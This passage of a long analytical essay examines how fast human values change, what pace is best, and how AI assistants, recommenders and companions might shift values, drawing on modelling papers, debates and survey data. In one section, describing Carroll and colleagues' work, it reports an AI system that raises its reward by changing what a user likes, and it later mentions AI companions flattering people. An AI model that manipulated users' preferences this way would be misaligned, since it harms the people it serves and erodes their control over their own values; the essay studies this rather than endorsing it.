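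This is no longer true if circumstances depend partly on people's values, as they do when legislators follow public opinion. The researchers add a number κ for how quickly institutions move towards what people currently value. Circumstances that outside causes alone would move at speed v now move at v/[1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]. When κ equals w, that is half of v without assistants, a third with the default assistant, and a twelfth with the strongly aligned assistant that updates slowly. In what the paper calls double stagnation, people who lag behind hold back their institutions, which then give them less reason to change.

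Sudden changes are harder still. In the one-person model, after a single jump in circumstances, someone with no assistant and w = 0.05 closes about two-thirds of the gap in 20 steps. With the strongly aligned, slow assistant, she takes about 240 steps to do the same. The researchers call such delays a kind of value lock-in, but they also prove that the system always settles eventually. For one person in unchanging circumstances, it settles with her values at E, so the delay is long but not permanent. The danger is that circumstances may jump again before she has caught up.

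The model assumes that adapting to circumstances is good. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish helpful drift from harmful drift. They also acknowledge that a strong pull towards older values may protect people if a society is abandoning human rights.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why having an assistant update as fast as possible could backfire if engineers train it to satisfy whatever a person wants at each moment. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into someone who likes them, and each one after that scores 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by changing what he likes.

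Training it on Bob's original preferences would avoid this. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. They compare eight ways to define alignment when preferences change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The designer of a single assistant therefore faces a similar choice between freezing and rushing.

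### The best responsiveness

In the Google DeepMind model, people always know which way circumstances have moved, so being more responsive always reduces their lag. Real people often misread their circumstances. After one horrifying crime, a town may conclude that strangers have become more dangerous when they haven't. A very responsive town will change its values after every such scare.

The following illustration includes these mistakes. Circumstances move at speed v, there is no assistant, and the signals people receive contain random noise of size s². Their lag is v/w, so its square is v²/w². Noise adds ws²/2, because more responsive people react more to false signals. The expected squared error is therefore

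v²/w² + ws²/2.

With v = 0.01 and s² = 0.4, this gives:

| Responsiveness w | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.0425 |

Someone whose society has a responsiveness of 0.1 can oppose both halving and doubling it without bias. The best responsiveness, w, satisfies w³ = 4v²/s², which here gives exactly 0.1. She can explain why each change would be worse and why the two harms balance at 0.1, as the reversal test requires.

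She only has to show that her society is near the best level of responsiveness, not exactly at it, which makes her position easier to defend. The total stays below 0.032 for any responsiveness between 0.08 and 0.125. If changing a society's responsiveness has any drawbacks, it may be best to leave it alone anywhere in that range.

But the best level of responsiveness, w, depends on how fast circumstances change. If they change eight times faster, v² is 64 times as large and the best w is four times as high, rising from 0.1 to 0.4. The error would then be 0.12, compared with 0.66 if people kept w at 0.1.

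The same trade-off appears in the mathematics of algorithms that follow a moving target. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, studied a method that moves step by step towards a target using noisy observations. Apart from the effect of the starting point, their upper bound on the error has one term that grows with the step size and another that is inversely proportional to its square. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, found the same pattern for a related class of problems. He also proved that, under certain conditions, no method can beat a well-chosen fixed step size by more than a constant factor, even one that uses future observations. The trade-off therefore comes at least partly from the problem itself, though real moral change may not resemble either problem.

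These results add three details that matter for values:

- A sudden move is harder to follow than a gradual one of the same total size. In Khodadadian's limit on the error, the part caused by movement depends on the sum of the squared moves. One move of ten points counts as 100, while ten moves of one point count as 10. This gives some support to Aaronson's emphasis on gradual change.
- Errors that persist call for smaller steps. If the correlation between one error and the next is about 0.78, the best step is half as large as it would be with independent errors. A rumour that everyone repeats for months should therefore move people less than the same number of separate reports.
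- The best step may shrink over time. When the target moves slowly compared with the noise, Cutler and colleagues found that it helps to begin with large steps and gradually reduce them. By analogy, a society that has good reason to think its values are badly wrong should be more responsive now than later.

None of this shows that there is a best speed of value change, because w in the example is responsiveness, not speed. Values follow circumstances, so once they have settled down they move at the same average speed v whether w is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. A person could consistently want people to respond faster and circumstances to change more slowly, since slower change in circumstances always reduces the error in this model. To show that there is also a best speed for circumstances, the model would have to include what people gain from changes in circumstances, such as new medicines.

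### Where the present might lie

Mowshowitz and Hanson disagree about whether the present pace of change is already too fast. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz told Hanson that our ability to adapt to the current rate of change was borderline, and that he saw many signs that people were not handling it well. Hanson thought people would still be adapting even if the economy doubled every year. He said most change now happens in the background. A century ago, people saw it all around them as they moved to cities and cars appeared, so the same rate of change disrupted their lives more.

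Hanson also argued that change can't happen faster than we can adapt, because our ability to adapt is one of the things that limit its speed. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominates the economy. If AI systems come to dominate it, they might adapt well to a speed that leaves most humans behind, and Hanson's limit would then not protect humans.

One kind of evidence would be how often societies reverse their moral changes. If a country reverses nine of every twenty changes within a generation, that suggests it is too responsive and is reacting to false signals. If it reverses none and keeps moving in the same direction, and its people regret each time that they didn't act fifty years earlier, it is probably too slow. But the people who judge the changes have grown up with the results, and the winners of a moral dispute may stop the losers from reopening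 it, so a change that nobody reverses may still have been a mistake.

Khodadadian offers a method for a learner that doesn't know how noisy its signals are or how fast the target is moving. The learner runs several trackers with different step sizes, compares how well they do, and combines them. Neighbouring countries do something similar when they respond to the same circumstances at different speeds. But comparing the trackers requires extra observations of the target that are right on average, and nobody has such observations of the values people ought to hold. Child mortality or the number of people fleeing a country can serve as a partial check, though these work better for values that affect health or safety than for views on, say, what people owe their ancestors.

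A defender of the present level might also argue that natural selection may have given people a sensible readiness to change their minds, just as it may have set the ratio of heart size to body size. But it would have done so when circumstances changed much more slowly, and if nothing else had changed since, people today would be too slow to adapt. The noise may have grown too, for instance because people now hear about shocking crimes from all over the world. In the example, if circumstances move eight times faster and the noise becomes 64 times as large, the best responsiveness stays the same. If the noise has grown by less than that, people should respond more readily than their ancestors did, and if it has grown by more, they should respond less readily.

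## The view that direction matters and speed does not

A society could respond to new circumstances at the best possible rate and still become crueller if those circumstances rewarded cruelty. Some people conclude that the pace of value change is the wrong thing to argue about. They are glad that slavery ended and afraid of what AI might do to human values, and in both cases they are thinking about where values are heading or how they get there. For them, whether slower change would be better depends on the change.

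### Fast abolition and fast indoctrination

In 1787, British campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Nobody polled the public, but suppose that opposition to the trade rose from 20 to 80 percent in that time. Imagine another country where 20 percent of people think a certain minority should have no rights. The government takes over the schools and newspapers, and twenty years later 80 percent think so. Opinion moved by an average of three percentage points a year in both countries. Most people today would have liked abolition to come sooner, and would want the indoctrination to be as slow as possible or not happen at all.

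Suppose each unit of change in a society's values makes the society better by an amount g, which is negative if the change makes it worse. If values change at a rate of r units a year, the society gains gr a year. Faster change is then better if g is positive, but if g is negative, slower change is better and a freeze is better still. Someone who holds this view and knows whether g is positive or negative can easily answer the reversal test, because she opposes faster change only when she would welcome slower change.

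She usually won't know the direction. Suppose g is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The expected gain is then (2p − 1)r a year. She should want faster change if she thinks improvement is more likely than decay, and slower change if she thinks it is less likely. If the two are equally likely, all speeds are equally good. She has no reason to prefer today's pace in any of these cases.

The formula assumes that speed doesn't affect direction, which is probably false. If societies that change quickly check their new values less carefully, as Hanson fears, then g falls as r rises, and there may be a best speed, though speed would matter only because of its effect on direction.

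### What makes a direction good

One standard is moral progress. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a project on AI and moral change, defines it as improvement in a society's moral beliefs and practices, citing the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. Either can improve without the other. A country might decide that slavery is wrong but keep its slaves, or free them only because machines have become cheaper.

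Judging moral change by its direction still requires a moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges by total happiness, and a devout traditionalist may both count the abolition of slavery as progress but disagree about the decline of religion. The standard works best among people who already agree about most moral questions.

One can avoid choosing a theory by asking, as in the example of Aristotle and slavery, whether the people whose values change would endorse the change on reflection. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz argued that much ancient religion was a kind of transaction: people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, and a worshipper who came to our time and saw that those reasons had gone would be fine with giving it up. Hanson replied that most people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, children, war or death as serving a function. A man who honours his father out of duty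 won't stop on learning that it no longer benefits him. So people may readily endorse losing values they held as a means to something else, but it is much less clear that they would endorse losing values they held for their own sake.

The timing of the reflection also matters. Someone who has been through the indoctrination in the example will probably endorse it, so the verdict should come from people before they go through it. But if they had to reflect for years, that might change their values too.

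The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about rather than by its direction. In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that when a person's values change, so does the standard they would use to judge the change, so it is unclear which standard should decide whether the change was good. She argues that one can still ask whether it came about legitimately.

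In Ammann's example, jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, so if Elsa's case is worse, it must be because of how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that what matters is how far people determine the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

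Daniel could not have given an ordinary reason for his efforts, because he didn't yet see what was good about jazz. Callard calls reasons like his "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a value the person has only partly grasped. A rule that allowed only changes people could fully justify in advance would forbid Daniel's change as well as Elsa's.

Ammann finds a third listener, Finley, harder to judge. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company chose its algorithm mainly to make money, and such platforms can be hard to stop using. Much of AI's influence on values may be like this, so a standard that is clear only in Daniel's and Elsa's cases would miss many of the cases people worry about.

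She also argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that it can be wrong to obstruct legitimate change. What the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse might obstruct it. When people measure what they care about, they pay attention to the measure and stop noticing what it leaves out. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI system that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria will apply them more consistently, and the firm may never find out that the criteria were wrong.

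These standards can disagree, as some invented cases show:

| Change | Moral progress? | Endorsed beforehand, on reflection? | Legitimate process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners persuade a country to end slavery | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Someone secretly drugs the water so that everyone opposes slavery | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A government teaches people to hate a minority | No | No | No |
| After free debate, people decide that animal suffering doesn't matter | No, on most views | Perhaps | Yes |

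Someone who judges only the process has to accept the result in the last row and reject the result in the second row. Ammann accepts that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes, presumably because people with bad aims would use such buttons too.

### Ancient China and arbitrary AI values

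Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though not especially happy, because those aren't his values. He would say the same of most past civilisations, though perhaps not all. Lantz paraphrases him as also saying in the conversation that most possible rearrangements of the world's atoms would be bad, and that he would accept the dangers of global government to prevent an AI from destroying everything good.

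He could live with a switch to the values of ancient China, even though it would undo four thousand years of change at once, so he is not objecting to speed. He thinks there is something consistent in how humans have adapted to their environments, which he broadly likes and attributes to how biological humans work.

Mowshowitz judges change by its source, and Hanson suspects this is plain partiality. But when Hanson suggested that Mowshowitz was using the difference between humans and AIs as a proxy for other differences he cared about, Mowshowitz agreed. People can check whether a proxy is accurate, so if some AIs turned out to be curious and to love their friends, Mowshowitz would have less reason to treat them differently from the ancient Chinese.

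His comparison is most convincing if AIs would have values picked more or less at random. Aaronson told Hanson that he didn't know what it meant to pick values at random, and that the practical question is which values the AIs people build are likely to have. Those AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson proposed dividing possible minds into those that would converge on similar values after enough experience and those that would drift. Many people put Plato in the first group because he was human. Hanson thought AIs might belong there too, since they start from where humans are now. Neither Hanson nor Mowshowitz had evidence that could settle this.

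It is also unclear whether Mowshowitz expects his Chinese civilisation to keep its values. He thinks most people from the past would reject slavery if they reflected on it, so he may be picturing a society whose values would improve. If its values could never change, he might like the offer less.

Hanson cares somewhat about direction, even though he is more relaxed about strange descendants than almost anyone. When Mowshowitz asked what would make him wish that nobody had built AI, Hanson said he found such judgements very hard, but admitted he would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with something vast and uniform.

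### Whether other humans would ruin the future too

If a future with slightly wrong values would be worthless, people may have to worry about other humans as well as AIs. Carlsmith explores this in *An even deeper atheism*.

He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future missing just one part of human values might lose nearly all its worth. For example, beings who never got bored might replay a single excellent experience forever, and beings without consciousness might build a splendid civilisation that nobody experienced. Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather particular small differences, so they don't show that every small difference would be disastrous.

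The more general argument is that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices and disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city and then end in opposite places. Under nearly all moral systems, giving to charity is right and stealing from the poor is wrong. But a superintelligent ruler who pursued one system as far as possible would go beyond the choices on which they agree.

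How bad this is depends on how the disagreement grows. Suppose a woman and her neighbour each give every possible future a score. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread and an average of zero, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If he picks his favourite future, she gets on average 90 percent of the score she would have got by choosing herself. That share stays the same however many futures he can choose from, so her values are fragile only if the correlation breaks down among the extreme futures. If it vanishes there, his favourite is worth no more to her than a random one. Carlsmith says people who make the argument need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation would break down.

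If it does happen, it could also happen between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and reason in much the same way, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might empty it. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which puts them at odds with nearly everybody.

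Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the obvious reply, that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. He calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis. Yudkowsky expects AIs to diverge because failed predictions help to correct false beliefs about the world, while the world doesn't correct values in the same way. This seems to count against the hypothesis, since it is hard to see why it would lead AIs astray when they reflect but not humans.

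Someone who follows this reasoning to the end can't trust even her later self, because reading a book or falling in love might permanently change her values, if only slightly. In the earlier formula, g is then negative in every direction, so the best speed is zero, even though speed was supposed not to matter.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many humans would do much better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he takes the argument as a sign that the problem is partly about power. People live peacefully beside neighbours they would never want as dictators of the universe, because laws and rivals prevent anyone from becoming one. He warns that a balance of power among many AIs wouldn't help humans if none of the AIs cared about them. Those who hold good values need enough power to protect those values, though they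 don't need to rule everything.

One reader replied that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were always bad for the people already in it, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too. He doubted that anyone would be better off among 800 million people than among eight billion, even though each person in the smaller population would have a larger share of power. This answers the most general form of the worry well. But the comparison fits AIs less closely, because newborn humans are helpless and grow up among people who can influence them. The reader also allowed that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans.

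### Training AI to follow moral progress

Qiu and colleagues tried to make the direction of moral change something an AI system could learn. They want AI systems to learn how human morality has improved and help that improvement continue, so that AI doesn't entrench today's moral blind spots.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and laws. For each of the nine centuries they trained a smaller and a larger language model on that century's writing, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They compared the models' values using 5,104 questions, covering 19 dimensions such as honesty and loyalty to one's group. Then they set an AI system three tasks:

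- Follow: keep up with people's values as they change from century to century.
- Predict: learn from the values seen so far and come close to those of later centuries.
- Coevolve: exchange influence with the simulated humans, whose values should end up close to those of later centuries.

So far, extrapolating moral trends has shown no clear advantage over copying current values. The simplest method retrains the system on current values at each step, while others project past changes forward in a straight line or along a curve. With the training technique that generally worked better, the simplest method scored 31.7 out of 45 on prediction, compared with 31.3 for the straight line and 30.1 for the curve. On the third task, the curve did best, scoring 39.0 out of 45 compared with 36.7 for the simplest method. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests only on the smaller models and call the results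 exploratory and far from conclusive.

"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" describes its approach as strictly value-neutral because it assumes nothing in advance about the direction of progress. But its scores for prediction and coevolution reward closeness to later centuries, so the method treats whichever values came later as better. Suppose there are only three centuries, and an AI's values have a similarity of 0.2 to the first, 0.6 to the second and 1 to the third. The scoring rule takes each century in turn and adds the highest similarity found from that century onwards, so the AI gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the centuries had come in the opposite order, the same AI would have scored 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8.

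The researchers acknowledge other problems with the data. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the mix of sources varies over time, so an apparent moral trend might partly reflect a shift from sermons to court records. The simulated humans also seem to capture historical values only to a limited degree. Perhaps most seriously, projecting a trend can't produce a new concept, and new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. A system trained only on thirteenth-century texts could predict more or less piety but would be unlikely to produce the idea of universal human rights.

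Later work avoids treating history as the standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* instead judges values by how well they fit present circumstances, though it makes no prescriptive ethical claims and says that resisting what society is doing can sometimes be a moral necessity. An abolitionist on an island whose whole economy depended on slavery would fit in badly but still be right. The paper also mentions work by Kanwal and Tran (2026), who want AI to keep the development of a user's preferences coherent and grounded. That might protect people from manipulation, but cruel values can also be coherent.

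### Can anyone change one value at a time?

All these attempts treat values as quantities that can go up or down, as the reversal test does. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects this picture and objects to the test because he thinks people are not bundles of parameters that can be adjusted separately. In *If and Then* (2007), he contrasts most known technology, which adapts the world to human limitations, with proposals to remove those limitations by changing human beings.

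This is at least as plausible for values as for intelligence. Suppose a woman comes to care less about obeying her parents. She may then think differently about whom to marry, whether to stay in her home town and what she owes her own children. One can't ask whether changing that value alone would be good, because she would become a somewhat different person with a different life. The rate of value change is even more artificial, since it adds up changes in many connected values as though each counted separately.

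A defender of the test can instead ask about a whole package, such as whether it would be good if people cared less about obedience, with everything that would follow. People answer such questions when they choose a school or vote on a family law. But the test needs an exact opposite, and a package usually has none. If caring less about obedience leads people to move to cities, caring more about it won't necessarily bring them back. Nordmann's objection is weaker against a specific proposal with a natural opposite, such as more or fewer hours of religious teaching in schools.

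Nordmann also complains that Bostrom and Ord neglect approaches to ethics that are concerned with neither consequences nor duties. Bostrom and Ord allow for duties, but someone might instead ask whether people who wanted to redesign their children's values would be arrogant or wise. The answer needn't depend on whether they wanted to strengthen or weaken a value.

He is harsher about the way Bostrom and Ord shift the burden of proof, which he compares to creationists' claim that the evidence for their view is as good as the evidence for evolution. This seems unfair, because the test places a burden only on critics who have rejected change in both directions. It doesn't treat every proposal for change as being as strong as the case for the present.

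### If the other side had won

People who care only about direction can still be biased towards the status quo, since they may approve of the direction history took simply because it shaped their values. A woman might think, for example, that values have improved greatly since 1800. If the losing side had won every major moral dispute since then, she would have grown up with the opposite values and would probably call that result progress too.

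Her approval is weak evidence that the changes were good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people approve of 95 percent of the good changes that shaped them and 90 percent of the bad ones. If she initially thought good and bad changes were equally likely, learning that people now approve should raise her confidence that the changes were good only from 50 to about 51 percent.

She needs evidence that would have been different if the change had been bad. For example, she can look at whether the winners persuaded their opponents or silenced them, and at what people who had lived under both arrangements thought of them. Abolition does very well by this standard. If the slave traders had won, the people they enslaved would still have objected, without needing the values of a later century. Such independent witnesses are harder to find for the shift from family duty to romance that Hanson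 mentions, because someone who grew up with either attitude might pity people who grew up with the other.

In another thought experiment, Lantz imagines that a time machine is about to send you to a random date, and asks whether you would rather arrive then or a hundred years later. He thinks people would tend to choose the later date, and that moral improvement might even be a deep tendency of history. But the later date usually offers better medicine and more food. If the random date is in the past, the later one is also usually closer to your own time, so you would expect its values to be more like yours. A medieval peasant who cared mainly about living among the faithful might choose the earlier date.

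The original reversal test applies to people who oppose change in both directions, including someone who wants the movement to stop where it is. Imagining the other side's victory is not quite the same test, because a woman can reject that direction and still welcome its opposite. Suppose instead that a man approves of every extension of rights up to about his twenty-fifth birthday and of none since, and thinks that going further and going back would both be worse. He may have a reason, perhaps that everyone who can suffer already has the rights they need. Without a reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence if moral progress had been completed at about the time he grew up.

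The same method can show what someone dislikes about AI's influence. Suppose a woman who values privacy objects that AI companions are flattering people into caring less about it. Would she also object if the companions flattered people into caring more about it? If she would welcome that, she objects to the values people end up with. If she would still object, she cares about the process, and she should be equally worried when AI uses it to persuade people of things she already believes.

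## How fast human values change, and what AI adds

Anyone who wants moral change to continue at its present pace, or who thinks that pace is too fast, needs to know what the pace is. The answer depends on what we count as a value and whose values we measure.

### What counts as a change of values

Katja Grace thinks that only instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, have changed much, so she and Robin Hanson could agree about every event in history and still disagree about how fast values have changed. As Lantz paraphrases her, she would be fine with coming to enjoy different foods, but would not want to stop caring about having food she enjoys. If she switched from broccoli to spinach and later to beans, her tastes would have changed twice, but she would still hold the underlying value.

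Hanson, who thinks core values have changed too, added that people often can't tell which of their values are core. Someone who wants both money and friends may not know whether she wants money so that people will like her, or wants people to like her so that she can make money. Grace agreed with him about this, which makes her own distinction hard to use. We could look at what people do when the two goals conflict. If a woman turns down a promotion because she would lose all her friends, she probably wanted money as a means to friendship. But people rarely face such clear choices, and Hanson noted that we can learn little from past choices about options very different from the ones people had.

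He also claimed that when people took up farming they gave up many of the values of foragers, and that wealth has since partly reversed this. People now accept hierarchy at work, like farmers, but at home they like travel, art and democracy, as he thinks foragers did. If he is right, comparing the first foragers with people today would miss most of the change in values, because the rate of change includes both the shift away from forager values and the partial return to them.

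Surveys show how often adults change their attitudes, such as whether they think the law should allow abortion. They can't show which values are core, because a person's attitude can change either when she starts to care about something new or when she learns a new fact.

### Most adults keep the attitudes they have

Between 2006 and 2014, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, questioned three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses 183 of the survey's measures of attitudes and behaviour to compare two models of how people change. In the active updating model, a person who changes her answer tends to keep the new one. In the settled dispositions model, she has a stable baseline, and a different answer reflects a passing mood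 or a mistake.

The third interview separates the two. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers, the expected third answer is

α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

α is a constant, β is how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is how much of that prediction comes from the second answer. If people update, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1. If they have settled dispositions, both answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5.

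One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would still have given the new answer at the third interview, because a person's unusual answer is as likely to have come in the first interview as in the second. 147 people did, so Kiley and Vaisey counted about 18 lasting changes, less than 1 percent of the sample.

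This subtraction probably undercounts. If 37 people had really changed their minds and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have kept the new answer. But 37 people are still only 1.6 percent of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items, about 40 percent. By their count, most items showed lasting change in less than 1 percent of people, and none in more than 5 percent. Some of the largest changes had little to do with values. For example, Americans' confidence in the leaders of the executive branch changed, but a new president had taken office between two of the interviews.

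If everybody's values drifted the same distance in the same direction, φ would not register it, because the constant α would absorb the shift. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addressed this by applying a second method to the same items, analysing each group of people separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model did better in 71 percent of them and the updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. They also tried a model in which nobody updates and the average answer never moves, and it fitted 83 percent of the cases acceptably. So most items had no large common shift.

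A change too rare to detect in four years can still matter over a lifetime, though. If 1.6 percent of people changed their minds for good every two years, and a different group did so each time, about a third would have done so after forty years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures from six long-running surveys in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. He found strong support for the view that people go on changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, but the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Slow change of this kind would fit both his findings and the four-year result.

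If adults mostly keep their attitudes, a society's attitudes change slowly, mainly as younger people with different views replace those who die. If adult life lasts 60 years, about one adult in sixty is replaced each year. Even if the newcomers are 50 percentage points more likely to hold some view than the people they replace, support for it rises by only about 0.8 points a year, and it would rise more slowly if people lived to 120.

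### The speed of change on same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster than that. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared hundreds of attitudes that American surveys had measured repeatedly and found that none had changed more or faster. The share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. Abortion is the more typical case. The share who thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion was 48.9 percent in 1972 and 43.9 percent in 2016.

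The pace varied. According to Burge (2019), who used the same survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from 29.6 percent in 2004 to 56.5 percent in 2014. Newcomers would have replaced about a sixth of adults in those ten years. Even if every newcomer had supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have risen by only 17 points. It rose by 27, so at least ten points must have come from people who changed their minds. If the gap in support between newcomers and those they replaced was a more realistic 50 points, people who changed their minds account for about 19 of the 27.

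Researchers who followed individuals or compared generations reached similar conclusions. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, tracked Americans from 2008 to 2016 and concluded that attitudes changed too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, report that in earlier research on whether same-sex relationships are wrong, change within generations mattered much more than replacement. Kiley and Vaisey found the same exception. All six of their questions about gay rights showed some updating, which they attribute to the issue's prominence in those years.

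It is less clear that these people changed their values. Rosenfeld gives part of the credit to gay people who came out to their friends and families in the 1990s. A man might have always thought that committed couples should be able to marry, but believed that gay people didn't form such couples until his brother introduced him to one. He would then have changed his opinion by correcting a false belief. Grace could say that his core values had stayed the same, while Hanson could reply that "committed couples should be able to marry" is just a more abstract description of what he values. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) also disputes the common story that Americans went remarkably quickly from disapproving of same-sex relationships to approving of them. Some people may have come to support a legal right without approving of the relationships it protects.

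Rosenfeld recalls that many scholars had until recently thought opposition to same-sex marriage insurmountable, and some thought that campaigning for it would backfire. In Gallup polls, support rose from 27 percent in 1996, according to Newsday, to 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. 560 The Answer's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* reports that support had fallen to about 65 percent by 2026, with a continuing decline among Republicans. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of four points either way, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026), so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than six points. Defending "the present pace" therefore meant defending rapid liberalisation in 2014, but may mean defending a slow retreat today.

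### Countries moving in different directions

World Values Survey interviewers questioned 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022 in the 76 countries that took part more than once. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The gap widened most on tolerance and personal freedom, mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but neighbouring countries became more alike in their values overall.

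Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32 to 49 percent. Opinion moved by 21 points in Australia and 17 in Pakistan, an average of 19. But averaging the two countries' answers first gives a fall of only two points, which could suggest that almost nothing had changed.

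The survey also gives some reason to doubt that value change is speeding up everywhere. Most of the divergence between countries took place in the earlier decades. Slower divergence doesn't necessarily mean that values changed more slowly, because countries that all move in the same direction at the same speed don't diverge. But Hanson's impression that values now change much faster than they used to needs better support than a few conspicuous examples. The World Values Survey also can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because it interviews different people each time.

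### What AI could change

AI might affect the values of adults, children, or whoever makes a society's decisions, and the survey evidence bears on each differently.

The obvious worry for adults is persuasion by AI, but their opinions on an issue can change without their values changing. If a chatbot convinces a woman that a tax cut would not raise wages, she may vote differently while caring about poor people as much as before. Changes in factual beliefs like this can shift opinion very fast. Rosenfeld notes that the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of the war in Vietnam rose from 22.5 to 56.9 percent between 1964 and 1972, faster than support for same-sex marriage ever rose. The war had changed, and many people turned against it because they no longer expected to win.

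To show that conversations with AI change values, an experimenter would have to ask people's opinions before and after the conversation, and again a year or more later, because Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that most new answers don't last. She would also have to compare their answers with those of people who had talked to the AI about something neutral, and ask about matters that never came up in the conversation. If the AI has persuaded a man to care more about animals, and not just to oppose one kind of cage, his views on fishing and pest control should also change a little.

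Even temporary effects could matter if AI keeps renewing them. Suppose a monthly conversation with an AI companion moves a man's attitude by 2 points, and half of his accumulated shift fades before the next one. After a few months, his attitude will be about 4 points from its baseline just after each conversation. If the conversations end, nearly all of the shift will be gone within half a year. But for as long as they continue, he will vote and raise his children according to the shifted attitude, even though his underlying disposition hasn't changed.

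Kiley and Vaisey found that changes are more likely to last when something outside the person supports them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes her more likely to keep going. An AI companion that remembers what its user said last month could similarly support a new attitude. It could equally support an old one, as in the Google DeepMind model where an outdated assistant holds its user back.

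AI may change values more through children than through adults. Kiley and Vaisey think that early experiences probably shape most attitudes on subjects like gender, race and civil liberties, and that people have largely settled them by adulthood. On a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, they found updating only among people aged 30 or younger. AI tutors and companions could therefore influence values most in childhood, which surveys of adults don't cover. A child born in 2022 will turn 18 in 2040, and if adult life lasts 60 years, people born since 2022 will make up only a third of adults in 2060. Surveys could show an ordinary pace of change for decades after AI began to change children's values.

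The third possibility is that AI systems take over decisions people used to make. Generational replacement takes decades among humans, but a government can replace every copy of an AI system in an afternoon. If a new version of a system that assesses benefit claims gives more weight to preventing fraud and less to preventing hunger, the change will affect claimants the next day, even though no citizen's values have changed.

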